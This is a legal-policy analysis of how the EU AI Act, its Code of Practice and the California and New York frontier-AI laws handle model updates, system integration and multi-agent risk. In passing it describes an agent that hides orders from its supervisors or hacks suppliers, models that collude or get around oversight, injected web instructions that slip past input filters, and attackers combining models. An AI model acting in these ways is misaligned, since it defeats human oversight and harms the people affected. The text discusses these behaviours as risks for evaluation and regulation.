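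Appendix 1.2 divides the characteristics of systemic risks into essential and contributing ones. The essential ones repeat the definition in Article 3(65). Reach is only a contributing characteristic, and it applies to risks that increase as more people use the model. Another contributing characteristic is "asymmetric impact", where a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm. A provider therefore can't treat a small number of users as proof of a small risk.

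Appendix 1.3.3 lists affordances and other possible sources of risk. They include:

- access to tools, computing power and physical systems, including critical infrastructure;
- scalability, such as the ability to run many copies at once;
- the way the provider releases and distributes the model;
- the level of human oversight;
- how easily someone could remove the model's guardrails or steal the model;
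- the number of business users and end-users.

The count of end-users includes people who use the model through another company's system, so the retailer's shoppers count even if they never registered with the developer. The appendix also covers interactions with other AI and facts that no developer controls, such as the number and skill of potential attackers.

These are things to consider when identifying risks. The appendix sets no number of users above which a signatory must do more, and it doesn't by itself require a test of the retailer's agent. But signatories must choose points during a model's life at which to run lighter evaluations, and the Code suggests that those points could be defined by user access or affordances. A developer could, for example, commit to testing its model again before opening it to the public or connecting it to a browser.

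### A popular model and an exclusive one

California and New York have no equivalent of the EU's designation. In both states, a model's user numbers and tools do not affect whether it is a frontier model. The companies with the most duties are selected by revenue, which is a poor measure of reach. A company that gives its model away may have a huge number of users but very little income, and a laboratory owned by a large conglomerate may pass the revenue test with hardly any users.

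Suppose a company uses 4 x 10^24 operations to train a modest chat model and offers it free to 50 million people in the EU. The model tends to favour one side in political arguments. Its training compute is below 10^25, so the company doesn't have to notify the Commission. The Commission could consider designating the model, and the number of end-users would support that, but most of the other criteria would weigh against it. If frontier models were equally slanted, the company could argue that the risk wasn't specific to high-impact capabilities.

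Even if the model were designated, its slant would fit poorly under any of the Code's specified risks. The closest is harmful manipulation, which concerns the "strategic distortion" of people's beliefs or behavior, but nobody designed this model to persuade anyone.

The Digital Services Act might suit this case better. If the company's service counts as an online platform or search engine, 50 million monthly users would put it above the threshold of 45 million, and it would have to assess effects on civic discourse and elections. Hacker and colleagues note that under recital 118 of the AI Act, compliance with the platform rules is presumed to be enough for models built into such services, unless significant systemic risks emerge that those rules don't cover. A chatbot that is neither a platform nor a search engine would fall outside both sets of duties. The model is also far below the compute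 threshold in California and New York.

Suppose another company uses 2 x 10^26 operations to train one of the world's most capable models and sells access to 200 vetted customers, some of them in the EU. The EU AI Act presumes that this model has high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission. Pointing to the small number of customers probably won't help. Under Article 3(65), foreseeable harm to public health or security can count instead of reach, and each customer could build a product for millions of people.

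The company could argue that restricting the release this way makes the model safe. Hacker and colleagues would be more receptive to that kind of argument than the Commission, because they think a very capable model with near-perfect guardrails might pose no systemic risk. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model, and a limit on customers looks much like a safeguard, because the company can lift it at any time.

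Limiting access to 200 vetted customers would matter in the risk assessment, because the company can watch them for misuse far more closely than it could watch 50 million strangers. But if one customer runs a power grid and connects the model to its controls, that connection may add more risk than the other 199 customers combined. The risk of theft also remains, since a thief needs only one copy of the model.

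In California and New York, this is a frontier model whether it has 200 customers or none. The number of customers matters only because it affects the company's revenue. If the company has no other income or affiliates, 200 customers paying $1 million a year each would leave it below the revenue threshold for large developers, while $3 million each would put it above.

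## When does an update count as a new model?

Developers keep changing a model after they release it. They train it further, connect it to new tools or let it compute for longer before it answers, often without changing its name. The model inside the retailer's refund agent may have changed several times since the retailer last tested the agent.

A law that requires a risk assessment for each model has to settle which changes require a new assessment. If every change counted as creating a new model, a developer might have to write a full report every week, but if only a new name counted, a model could become far more capable than the one the developer assessed. The EU treats a model as the same one after nearly all of its provider's own updates, and the Code of Practice then requires a new assessment when something important changes. California and New York require a new report for a "substantially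 modified" model and mostly let the developer decide what that means.

### Where a model's life begins

Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from a huge amount of data. Post-training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, comes afterwards. In its guidelines, the European Commission starts a model's "lifecycle" at the beginning of the large pre-training run, not counting smaller experimental runs before it. Anything the provider later does to the model, or has someone else do on its behalf, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, before or after release. The Commission chose this broad reading because providers build models through overlapping steps, such as distillation and merging weights, which make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

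A provider therefore has to assess systemic risks continuously throughout the model's lifecycle, including after release, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. It also has to keep the model's technical documentation up to date.

The grace period for models released before August 2025 runs until 2 August 2027, and the European Commission applies it to a model's entire lifecycle. If a provider released a model in July 2025 and has updated it heavily since, the newest version could still be covered. A competitor that started a fresh pre-training run that autumn has had to meet the full duties since release, even if its model is weaker.

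An outside company's changes, by contrast, can create a new model if they significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rule of thumb is that they do so when they use more than a third of the original training compute. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk uses a third of 10^25 instead, or about 3.3 x 10^24 operations. If its changes use more than that, it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission. Few modifications are that large today. The original provider has no such limit and could use twice the original compute on reinforcement learning without creating a new model.

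### Many versions, one model

The Code of Practice also distinguishes between a model and its versions. According to the glossary in the Future of Life Institute's edition, one model can have many versions, such as copies fine-tuned for different purposes, connected to different tools or fitted with different safeguards. For risk assessment, "model" means all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use.

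This stops a signatory from assessing only the safest version of its model. A developer's public chatbot may be trained to refuse to help with a cyberattack, while an internal copy without that training would help. The internal copy shows roughly what someone could do with the model after stealing it or getting around its refusals.

When the Code compares models, however, "model" means a single version. For example, the Code exempts a model from the security commitment if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. Comparing families of versions would often give no answer, since the strongest version in a family might be ahead of the downloadable model and the weakest behind it.

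### When a signatory has to reassess

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory carries out a full assessment. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. The Model Report must justify the conclusion and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, so the signatory sets some of its own triggers in advance.

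Under Measure 7.6, the signatory must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The measure gives these examples:

- One of the conditions that the signatory listed has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further post-training, access to more tools or an increase in inference compute, which is the computing a model uses while it answers.
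- The way people use the model, or build it into AI systems, has changed materially.
- There has been a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one.
- New testing methods or other developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

None of this depends on whether the model is new. Two of the changes in the second example, tools and inference compute, don't alter the model's weights.

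To update its report, a signatory must repeat the full assessment, although it may keep the parts that are still appropriate. If it deliberately changes the model and plans to release the change, it must finish the assessment and the updated report before the release. If the update has another cause, such as an incident, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish them. The AI Office should then receive the report within five business days of the signatory approving it internally. The Office may give a signatory acting in good faith up to 15 more business days, but the signatory must send an interim report straight away.

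None of this requires the AI Office's permission, unlike many changes to aircraft and medical devices. The signatory judges for itself whether a change is material, a word the Code never defines. When it first decides that the risks are acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for, among other things, later improvements in capability. It could argue that a modest improvement falls within that margin and leaves the justification intact. But Measure 7.6 lists a material change in capabilities as a ground for updating, so this argument weakens as the improvement grows. Signatories must keep track of their key decisions and produce the record if the AI Office asks, so the Office can at least examine a decision not to update.

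The six-month rule limits this discretion. A signatory must send an updated report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed", if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk it has identified. The first exception omits the word "materially", so a series of small improvements should still lead to an update, even if the signatory thought each one trivial.

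### Similarly safe or safer models

That last exception comes from Appendix 2, which reduces the work for a model that is no more dangerous than one the signatory already understands, called a "safe reference model". The reference model has usually been through the full assessment with acceptable results, and the AI Office has received its Model Report. It can also be a model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. Either way, the signatory must know enough about how the reference model works, which the Code assumes if the model is the signatory's own, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

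The other model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur. The model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on quick tests of general ability and of abilities related to that risk. There must also be no known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. The signatory can disregard a small gain in capability if it doesn't materially raise the risk.

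A model that qualifies needs no independent outside evaluation for that risk, and the signatory doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to it after release. If the model qualifies generally, the signatory also doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report. The signatory must still write the report and explain in it why the model meets the conditions.

Because the conditions rely on test scores, the relief is mostly useful for smaller, cheaper or slightly altered versions and seldom for a new flagship. It can also lapse if the reference model turns out to be less safe than the signatory thought. The signatory then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. That is quite a long time to leave a model on the market after losing the main reason for thinking it safe, although the other grounds for an update still apply.

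### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

SB 53 has no rule for when a model's lifecycle begins. Under the text in AGORA, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The act defines neither "new" nor "substantially modified". Instead, a large frontier developer must describe in its safety framework how it determines when its models are modified enough to need a report.

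Cooley notes that New York's original act did not require such a report. The amended act, as published by the New York State Senate, copies California's wording, except that the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer decides when an update counts as a new model. A framework in which the developer only promised to consider each update on its merits would be easier to challenge in New York than in California.

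Large developers therefore write their own test, but both acts require them to comply with their frameworks. If a company promises in its framework to publish a new report after any large gain in hacking ability, it breaks the law by skipping one. It can relax the test later, but it must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so they don't have to explain when they count an update as a new model.

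New York's new office could use its rule-making power to define "substantially modified" for everyone. California's Department of Technology reviews three definitions each year, but that phrase isn't one of them.

In both acts, the rule for counting compute names two "material modifications", and both are kinds of further training. This suggests that a modification has to change the trained model, which new tools and longer computation do not. A regulator could argue from the acts' broad definition of a model that these changes also count, but the developer would have the stronger argument unless its own framework covered them.

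*More on SB 53*, a critical commentary on the bill, asks whose modifications count. The final text mostly answers this by requiring a report from a frontier developer that deploys the modified version. A start-up that fine-tunes a downloaded model therefore doesn't have to report if it has never trained a frontier model. The original developer doesn't seem to have to report either, because it hasn't deployed the start-up's version. If one frontier developer modifies and releases another's model, the wording appears to require a report, although the test in the modifying developer's framework has to cover only "its" models.

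### The tests developers have written

JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, advises developers to define "substantial modification" in their internal policy, and mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers had been writing similar criteria for several years to decide when a model needed to be evaluated for safety again.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a comprehensive assessment once a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had one. A model met this standard through either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better methods, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better way to measure those improvements. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for evaluations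 at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 relied more on judgement. It covered new frontier models, as well as significant changes in how the company deployed an existing model, such as releasing the weights or adding significant features, if those changes meant the earlier reports no longer reasonably applied. It covered incremental updates and distilled models only if their capabilities had increased by an unexpectedly significant amount.

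Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's tests used numbers that an outsider could in principle check, but neither test was well suited to a new tool. OpenAI's test covered tools but left most of the decision to the company.

The companies have since moved towards regular reports and triggers based on capability. According to *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026), Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months that cover all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. A May 2026 revision also changed the rules for updates between reports. Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds that prompt its staff to examine how close a model is to a dangerous level of capability.

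Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties under SB 53 and keeps its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Its proposal for a federal law would have developers update their published safety reports when they "substantially modify" a model, which would put the same vague phrase into federal law.

OpenAI uses one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for both SB 53 and the EU Code, and Samadi notes that it includes triggers for updating Model Reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, combines the two sets of rules in a similar way in its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code. If a developer used the Code's grounds as its test in California, new tools and more inference compute could require a report there too. That would probably be the most sensible test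 available, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to use it.

### Disputes over reports

In the best-known complaint under SB 53 so far, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, although the model had a safety report (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputes this, saying that its Preparedness Framework was ambiguous and that a statement in the safety report was meant to clarify it. State officials would not say whether they were investigating. The case shows that compliance can depend on the wording of a framework the developer wrote itself. A test for "substantially modified" would be open to the same kind of argument.

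In April 2025, before SB 53 became law, a dispute arose over OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's safety tests. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. To support that claim under SB 53, the company would have to show both that the model took no more than 10^26 operations to train and that it wasn't a substantially modified version of a model that took more.

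### One model over a year

Suppose a large frontier developer has signed the Code and offers its model in the EU, California and New York. It releases the model in February 2027, when all three laws are in force, and keeps changing it until December.

| Change | EU, under the Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| February: first release, after 1.2 x 10^26 operations of training | New model: full assessment and Model Report | New frontier model: transparency report |
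| April: 2 x 10^25 operations of extra reinforcement learning, with a clear gain in hacking tests | Same model: new assessment and updated report before release | Report if the developer's own test counts the change as substantial |
| June: access to a web browser and a tool for running code | Same model: updated report before release if the change is material | Probably no report, unless the developer's test covers tools |
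| August: ten times as much inference compute | Same model: updated report before release, unless earlier tests already covered this level | Probably no report, unless the developer's test covers inference compute |
| October: a smaller distilled version, using 8 x 10^24 operations | Depends on how the developer made it | Depends on how the developer made it |
| December: release of a successor from a new pre-training run, using 3 x 10^26 operations | New model: notification, full assessment and Model Report | New frontier model: transparency report |

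The April update adds about 17% to the model's training compute. If the developer's framework defines a substantial modification as one that adds at least 25%, the update would need no new report in California or New York, however much better the model had become at hacking. If the framework relied on test results instead, the update would need one. In the EU, the percentage doesn't matter. Every signatory must assess the risk that its model enables large cyberattacks, so a clear gain in hacking ability is hard to dismiss as immaterial.

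In June the weights stay the same, but the model can now read web pages written by strangers and run its own programs. The Code lists access to additional tools as a possible ground for an update, so the developer would need a good reason not to reassess.

A careful developer may already have dealt with the August change. The Code requires signatories to test for a model's full abilities, for example by varying how much compute it can use. If the developer tested the model in February with ten times the inference compute it planned to offer, the original justification may still hold. But if it tested only the low-compute setting, it has to repeat the work before offering the high-compute one.

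Even if the developer had decided that none of these changes was material, it would still have had to send the AI Office an updated report in August, six months after release. California and New York have no equivalent deadline for a model. Both states require large developers to review their frameworks every year, but the review doesn't have to include testing the model again.

The October version is the hardest case. If the developer makes it by removing some of the large model's weights and training the rest, that looks like further development of the February model. In the EU, the small model would then be another version of the February model and might qualify for the relief for similarly safe models. In California and New York, the original training run would probably count towards the small model's training compute total, which would make it a frontier model too.

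Alternatively, the developer could train a new, small network from scratch on the large model's answers. If that involves a large pre-training run, it seems to begin a new lifecycle. Since the large model's training doesn't count, the small one might stay below 10^25 operations and escape the presumption of systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines don't quite settle this. They mention distillation as one way a provider develops a single model, but their annex on compute allows for both possibilities. Under the California and New York laws, the small network would fall far below the threshold and would be hard to describe as a modified version of another model.

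A developer could have very different duties for two products with similar abilities because of how it made them. That is a poor reason to treat the products differently if the regulator is concerned with what a model can do.

The December model is new under all three laws, but the duties begin at different times. In the EU, its lifecycle starts with the pre-training run, and the notification is due at about the same time. California and New York don't require the transparency report until the developer makes the model available to others. The February model's lifecycle continues in the EU as long as the model stays in use. Its six-month updates stop once the model is no longer among the developer's most capable, but a serious incident or a new tool could still require another assessment.

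## Must developers assess the systems their models are built into?

Developers that signed the Code of Practice must test a model with the kinds of software and tools that customers are likely to give it, but they don't have to test any particular customer's product. The AI Act still requires developers that didn't sign to assess the risks from their model's use, but it doesn't specify a set-up for the tests. SB 53 doesn't require developers to test a model inside a system, and the amended RAISE Act doesn't appear to either.

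### A chapter about models that also mentions systems

Recital (b) of the Code's Safety and Security chapter (in the Future of Life Institute's edition) limits the chapter to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". But it adds that risk assessment should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the architecture of the system around the model, other software that may contain the model, and the computing power available while the model answers.

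The reason, according to the recital, is that these things affect what a model does, for example by making its safeguards more or less effective. Suppose a developer's filter blocks harmful requests that people type into a chat window. Once the model can browse the web, a web page may contain a harmful instruction, which a filter that checks only the user's messages would miss. A test in the chat window would therefore give the developer false confidence, even though the model's weights are the same in both cases.

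A recital doesn't create a duty by itself. The commitments are in the Code's measures and appendices, and several of them apply the recital's idea.

### Testing with the tools that customers will use

The strongest commitment is in Appendix 3.2, which deals with elicitation. This means getting a model to show everything it can do, so that a low score reflects the model's limits and not a poor test. Evaluators might give the model more time to compute, write better instructions for it or connect it to tools. At a minimum, a signatory must:

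- match the ability of the relevant attackers to get results out of the model;
- match the model's "expected use context", for example by giving it equivalent scaffolding or tools.

Matching the attackers will often be more demanding. If the signatory is worried about a criminal group attacking a hospital's network, its evaluators need to give the model the kind of hacking software such a group could build, even if no legitimate customer would use it.

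To work out the expected use context, the signatory must consider the systems that anyone plans or is considering for the model. It must also consider existing systems that use similar models, if it knows about them and can't rule out that its own model will be used in a similar way. The Code's glossary defines a similar model by its capabilities, propensities and affordances, so a competitor's model can count. If the signatory knows that purchasing agents run on rival models, it therefore probably has to test its own model with comparable tools, even if none of its customers makes such an agent.

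The tools only have to be equivalent, so a signatory could build an imitation marketplace, with invented suppliers and a payment tool that moves no money, without ever looking at a customer's software. But the Code also requires "external validity", meaning the results must be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. An imitation marketplace with three honest suppliers would be a poor guide to how an agent behaves when it deals with thousands of suppliers, some of them fraudulent. A signatory can support external validity by documenting how the test differs from the real world and by using varied test environments.

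These evaluations cover only systemic risks, so even if the developer tested its model with a payment tool, it wouldn't have to check whether the retailer's agent refunds the right amount. Appendix 3 applies only to full assessments, such as the one before release. Signatories don't have to follow it in the lighter evaluations they run at other times, so a developer could run a quick automated test without tools.

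### Watching and documenting the model in use

Under Measure 3.5, a signatory that sells or uses AI systems containing its own model must monitor the model as part of those systems after release. For other companies' systems, it must gather information about the model's effects more generally, and the Code suggests methods such as user feedback, incident forms and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. If another company's system uses the model to pay a supplier, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can see the model's payment request but may never learn whether the payment went through. If customers download the model, the developer may not even see the request.

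Under the same measure, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. This lets the evaluators test the model in a system they design. It doesn't give them access to the retailer's agent, because the retailer hasn't signed the Code.

Measure 7.3 requires the signatory to tell the AI Office, in the Model Report, what it assumes about how people will use the model and build it into AI systems, and how uncertain those assumptions are. For example, a signatory might have judged a risk acceptable because it assumed that a person would approve every large payment. Once that assumption is in the report, the AI Office can ask whether customers really require that approval.

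The signatory must also describe how it elicited the model's abilities in each relevant evaluation, and include at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs. For an agent, a sample might be a full record of the steps it took. That should let the AI Office tell whether the model had a browser and a payment tool or only answered exam questions. The public may learn much less, because a signatory that has to publish a summary of the report need only give a "high-level" description of the results and safeguards.

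Measure 10.1 requires signatories to write a detailed description of how the model fits into AI systems, including how the software components feed into one another. They must give the description to the AI Office on request and keep it for at least ten years after the model's release.

### How much does a developer have to know?

The Code limits these commitments to what a developer could reasonably foresee or actually knows. Recital (b) covers what is "reasonably foreseeable", which depends on what a careful developer would have expected. Appendix 3.2 covers existing uses of similar models only if they are "known to the Signatory", and Measure 10.1 applies only "insofar as the Signatory is aware" of the details.

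Appendix 3.2 has no such condition for systems "planned or considered" for the model, and it doesn't specify whose plans count. A customer's plans might count, but a developer can hardly reproduce a system it hasn't been told about.

Limiting developers' duties to what they actually know gives them a reason not to ask customers about the systems they build. A developer that interviews its hundred largest customers will have more to test and document than one that never contacts them, and no measure requires such interviews.

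Other parts of the Code make deliberate ignorance harder to defend. Signatories must gather information that isn't tied to their own model, for example through market analysis. They also recognise the importance of cooperating with downstream providers, possibly through agreements to share information, and accept that the Code should be interpreted according to its purpose. The AI Office could reasonably object if an assessment left out a popular type of agent that a trade magazine had described, but it would have a much weaker case if a customer had kept the agent's design secret.

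### What the AI Act requires of everyone

Article 55 of the EU AI Act binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not the provider signed the Code. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its "use".

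The word "use" matters because people almost always use a model through some system. A provider that assessed its model only as a bare text generator would struggle to show that it had assessed the risks from the model's use. However, the article separates evaluating the model from assessing the risks, so a provider could argue that it may test the model alone and assess the risks from agents through written analysis.

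The reference to the state of the art weakens that argument. If leading developers routinely test their models with tools, a test without tools no longer reflects the state of the art. The European Commission would probably ask a non-signatory such as Meta why its tests were less realistic than those in the Code. But Meta could propose a different method, and the Commission would have to judge it against the Act.

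The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* also requires providers of models with systemic risk to document in detail, "where applicable", "the system architecture" and how its software components fit together. This wording is odd in a list about models. The drafters may have carried it over from *Annex IV*, which uses almost the same phrase in its list of documentation for high-risk AI systems.

Annex XI can be read narrowly to cover only software that the provider supplies around the model, such as filters. A broader reading would include customers' systems, as Measure 10.1 does when the signatory knows about them. The narrow reading seems more natural for a binding duty, since a provider can't describe the architecture of thousands of products it has never seen. On either reading, the provider has to describe the architecture but doesn't have to test it.

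| Subject | Every provider of a model with systemic risk | Signatories of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | State-of-the-art evaluation of the model, including adversarial testing | Tests that match attackers' abilities and the software and tools in the expected use |
| Risk assessment | Systemic risks from the model's development, placing on the market or use | The same risks, taking account of foreseeable system architecture, other software and inference compute |
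| Monitoring | Keeping track of serious incidents and reporting them | Wider monitoring after release, including of the model inside the signatory's own systems |
| Documentation | System architecture, "where applicable" | Known integrations, plus assumptions about future ones |

### One company makes the model, another makes the system

The Code doesn't extend to customers' products because the EU AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. According to Recital 97, models are essential components of AI systems but aren't systems on their own. Adding a user interface can be enough to turn a model into a system, so even a simple chatbot counts as one.

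In its guidelines, the European Commission explains who has which duties:

- If a developer builds its own model into its own system and sells the system, it has the duties for both.
- If it supplies the model to another company in the EU, it has the duties for the model. The company that builds and sells the system has whatever duties apply to that system.
- If it supplies the model to a company outside the EU, and that company sells its system in the EU, the developer is still the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly excluded use in the EU, the company that sells the system becomes the model's provider.

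The exception for excluded models could be harsh on the company that builds the system. If the model has systemic risk, that company would take on the Article 55 duties even though it may never have seen the model's weights or training records.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer's duties for a model continue when the model becomes part of a product, so the developer can't avoid them by selling only finished systems. The Act's detailed risk-management duties for systems apply mainly to high-risk uses, and many agents will never be high-risk. For those agents, the model's developer may be the only company the Act requires to look for systemic risks.

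Under *Article 53* of the EU AI Act, the model's developer must give the company that builds the agent enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet its own duties, subject to protection for trade secrets. *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the types of system the model is suitable for, the technical means of integrating it, and how it can interact with outside hardware or software.

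Annex XII doesn't include the results of the developer's evaluations, which go into the documentation for the AI Office. A company building an agent might therefore learn that the model can use a browser without learning whether the developer ever tested it with one. The company could argue that it needs details of the testing to understand the model's limitations, but the developer might call them a trade secret. Article 53 also doesn't require the company to tell the developer what it has built, although the developer would need that information to make its tests realistic.

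### Who supervises a developer's own systems?

The AI Omnibus changed Article 75, which covers supervision when a model and the system around it come from the same source. According to recital 31 of the amendment, the AI Office should have exclusive competence over a system if the same provider, or two providers in the same undertaking (roughly a corporate group), developed the system and its model (European Union, 2026). A developer therefore can't move its chatbot to a national supervisor by having a sister company build it.

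The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of platforms and search engines classed as very large under the Digital Services Act, whoever made the model. It doesn't supervise companies that only use a system, unless they belong to the provider's group.

The European Union left national authorities to supervise several kinds of system even when the model's developer also built the system. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, high-risk systems for critical infrastructure, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities or banks. If a developer sold its own agent for controlling a power grid, a national authority would supervise the agent and the AI Office would supervise the model. Recital 31 justifies such exceptions by citing specialist supervision in particular sectors, but the exception for critical infrastructure divides supervision where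 a failure could be especially harmful.

The AI Office can demand information, open investigations and carry out on-site inspections for the systems it supervises. A national authority with good reason to suspect a breach can ask the Office to act, and the Office must respond within four months.

None of this requires developers to test more. The amendment changes who enforces the duties for these systems, and few of those duties apply to an ordinary chatbot. It helps in practice because the AI Office can now both examine a developer's chatbot and read the Model Report for the model inside it. If the developer assumed in the report that the chatbot would ask before spending money, the Office can check whether it does.

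### California and New York

SB 53 mentions other software only in its definitions. Under the text in AGORA, supplying a model for "combination with other software" counts as deploying it, so a developer that supplies a model to a company building agents must publish a transparency report. But the report is due by the time it supplies the model, when the agent may not exist yet.

In the report, the developer can list "purchasing" as an intended use without testing the model on a single purchase.

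A large frontier developer has more duties, but none specifies a set-up for testing. In its safety framework, it must describe how it assesses whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", how it applies mitigations, and how it reviews both before deployment. A developer could satisfy that wording by testing the model alone. The law's provision on internal use comes closer to requiring an assessment of a system, because it covers models that get around oversight mechanisms, but it doesn't concern customers' products.

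The definition of catastrophic risk still gives an argument for testing models with tools. It includes risk from a model's "use", and it excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model didn't materially contribute. This implies that a disaster caused by an agent can count, and a developer that never considered agents would have missed an obvious way for such a disaster to happen. But the act doesn't set a minimum standard for the tests.

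The developer's own promises may matter more. If a developer states in its framework that it tests models with browsers and code-running tools, it has to do so. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If testing inside realistic systems became a consensus practice, the developer would have to address it, though it could perhaps explain why it takes a different approach.

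SB 53 lets developers put the required information in a system card. A large developer must summarize its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to say which tools the model had during the tests. It could therefore report a low score on hacking tasks without disclosing that the model couldn't run code. The act also bans false or misleading statements, and someone could challenge the card by arguing that this omission made the score misleading.

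New York's position is probably the same. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the amended act kept several of New York's own provisions, but, as Gluck found, the act prescribes no specific tests. The state's new office might be able to prescribe them through its rule-making power, if a court agreed that the power covers testing.

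### A purchasing agent

Suppose a large frontier developer has signed the Code and sells access to its model in the EU, California and New York. A software company uses the model to build a purchasing agent, which it sells to factories and hospitals. The agent reads suppliers' websites, compares offers and can spend up to 20,000 euros per order without approval.

If the developer knows that similar agents already run on rival models, it should expect this use and test the model before release with a browser, a payment tool and realistic instructions from a buyer. Its evaluators might check whether the model breaks into a supplier's computer to secure a scarce part, hides orders from the people supervising it, or helps someone acquire materials for a weapon by spreading orders across many suppliers. The Code's specified risks include large cyberattacks, loss of control and help with acquiring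 such weapons. The developer can leave mistakes like overpaying for printer paper to the software company, because they aren't systemic risks.

The developer doesn't have to test the agent's actual spending limit or the software company's instructions. Suppose the company later adds a connection that lets the agent change suppliers' stored bank details. Measure 10.1 doesn't require the developer to document a connection it doesn't know about. If the developer learns of the connection, for example because the company's engineers ask for help with it, the developer must add what it has learned to its documentation and consider whether the change is important enough to require an updated Model Report.

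The software company has a right to information about the model but few safety duties, because purchasing isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the developer bought the company and itself sold the next version of the agent, the AI Office would take over supervision from the national authority, and the developer would have to monitor its model inside the agent.

If the developer and the software company offered their products only in California and New York, neither state's act would explicitly require either of them to test the model with a payment tool, unless the developer had promised to in its own framework.

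## Must developers assess how their models interact with other models?

The purchasing agent may have to deal with suppliers' agents that run on other developers' models. Developers that signed the Code of Practice must consider such interactions when they look for systemic risks. The Code doesn't expressly require a multi-agent evaluation, a test in which several AI agents work together or compete. A signatory may still have to run one if it knows that customers will use its model alongside other agents. SB 53 and the RAISE Act neither mention nor exclude interaction between models.

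### Where the Code mentions other AI

The Future of Life Institute's edition of the Safety and Security chapter refers to other AI in several places, but few of these references create a firm duty.

| Place in the Code | Subject | What a signatory must do |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.3.2 | A model's tendency to collude with other AI, or to mis-coordinate or conflict with it | Consider it as a possible source of systemic risk |
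| Appendix 1.3.3 | Access to other AI as a tool, and interactions with other AI | Consider both as possible sources of systemic risk |
| Measure 3.1 | The capabilities of other models on the market | Gather information beyond its own model; market analysis is one suggested method |
| Measure 5.1 | Safe "ecosystems of AI agents", for example through ways to identify models, special communication protocols or tools for monitoring incidents | Adopt appropriate safeguards; this is one suggested kind |
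| Commitment 7 | Models whose assessments make sense only together | Nothing extra; it may write one Model Report for all of them |
| Measures 7.1 and 7.3 | Use of the model to develop, oversee or evaluate models, and use of other AI to develop it further | Describe both in the Model Report |

Two bidding agents would be colluding if they kept prices high without being told to. Agents mis-coordinate when they obstruct each other despite having compatible goals, and conflict when they pursue different goals at each other's expense. The Code's term "AI model" includes models without systemic risk, so the cheap model that summarises complaints for the retailer counts as another AI model.

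The Code also requires signatories to protect their models from insider threats, which may include AI. Its description of loss of control includes a model that creates or improves other AI on its own.

### From a list of risks to a test

Every signatory must assess the Code's four specified risks, which concern weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also identify other risks by listing those its model might pose and analysing where each could come from. The two appendices on other AI apply at that step. The signatory then uses what it has learned to write scenarios, work out how the harm could happen and evaluate the model.

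A signatory that never considered whether its model might collude would have skipped part of this process. One that considered it and recorded good reasons for thinking the risk small has probably done enough at the identification stage.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) interprets the Code as explicitly covering coordination failures and collusion with other AI. That is correct for risk identification, but other provisions determine whether anyone has to test for these risks.

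The best argument that developers must test how their models interact with other models comes from Appendix 3.2, which requires evaluators to test a model under conditions that match its expected use, including its access to tools. Appendix 1.3.3 counts other AI models as tools. If customers let the model hand work to other models, the signatory should therefore give it access to equivalent models during testing.

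Evaluators must also match what attackers can do. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, which showed that attackers can combine individually safe models to do harmful tasks that none of them does reliably alone. A signatory that takes this finding seriously can hardly test for misuse using only its own model.

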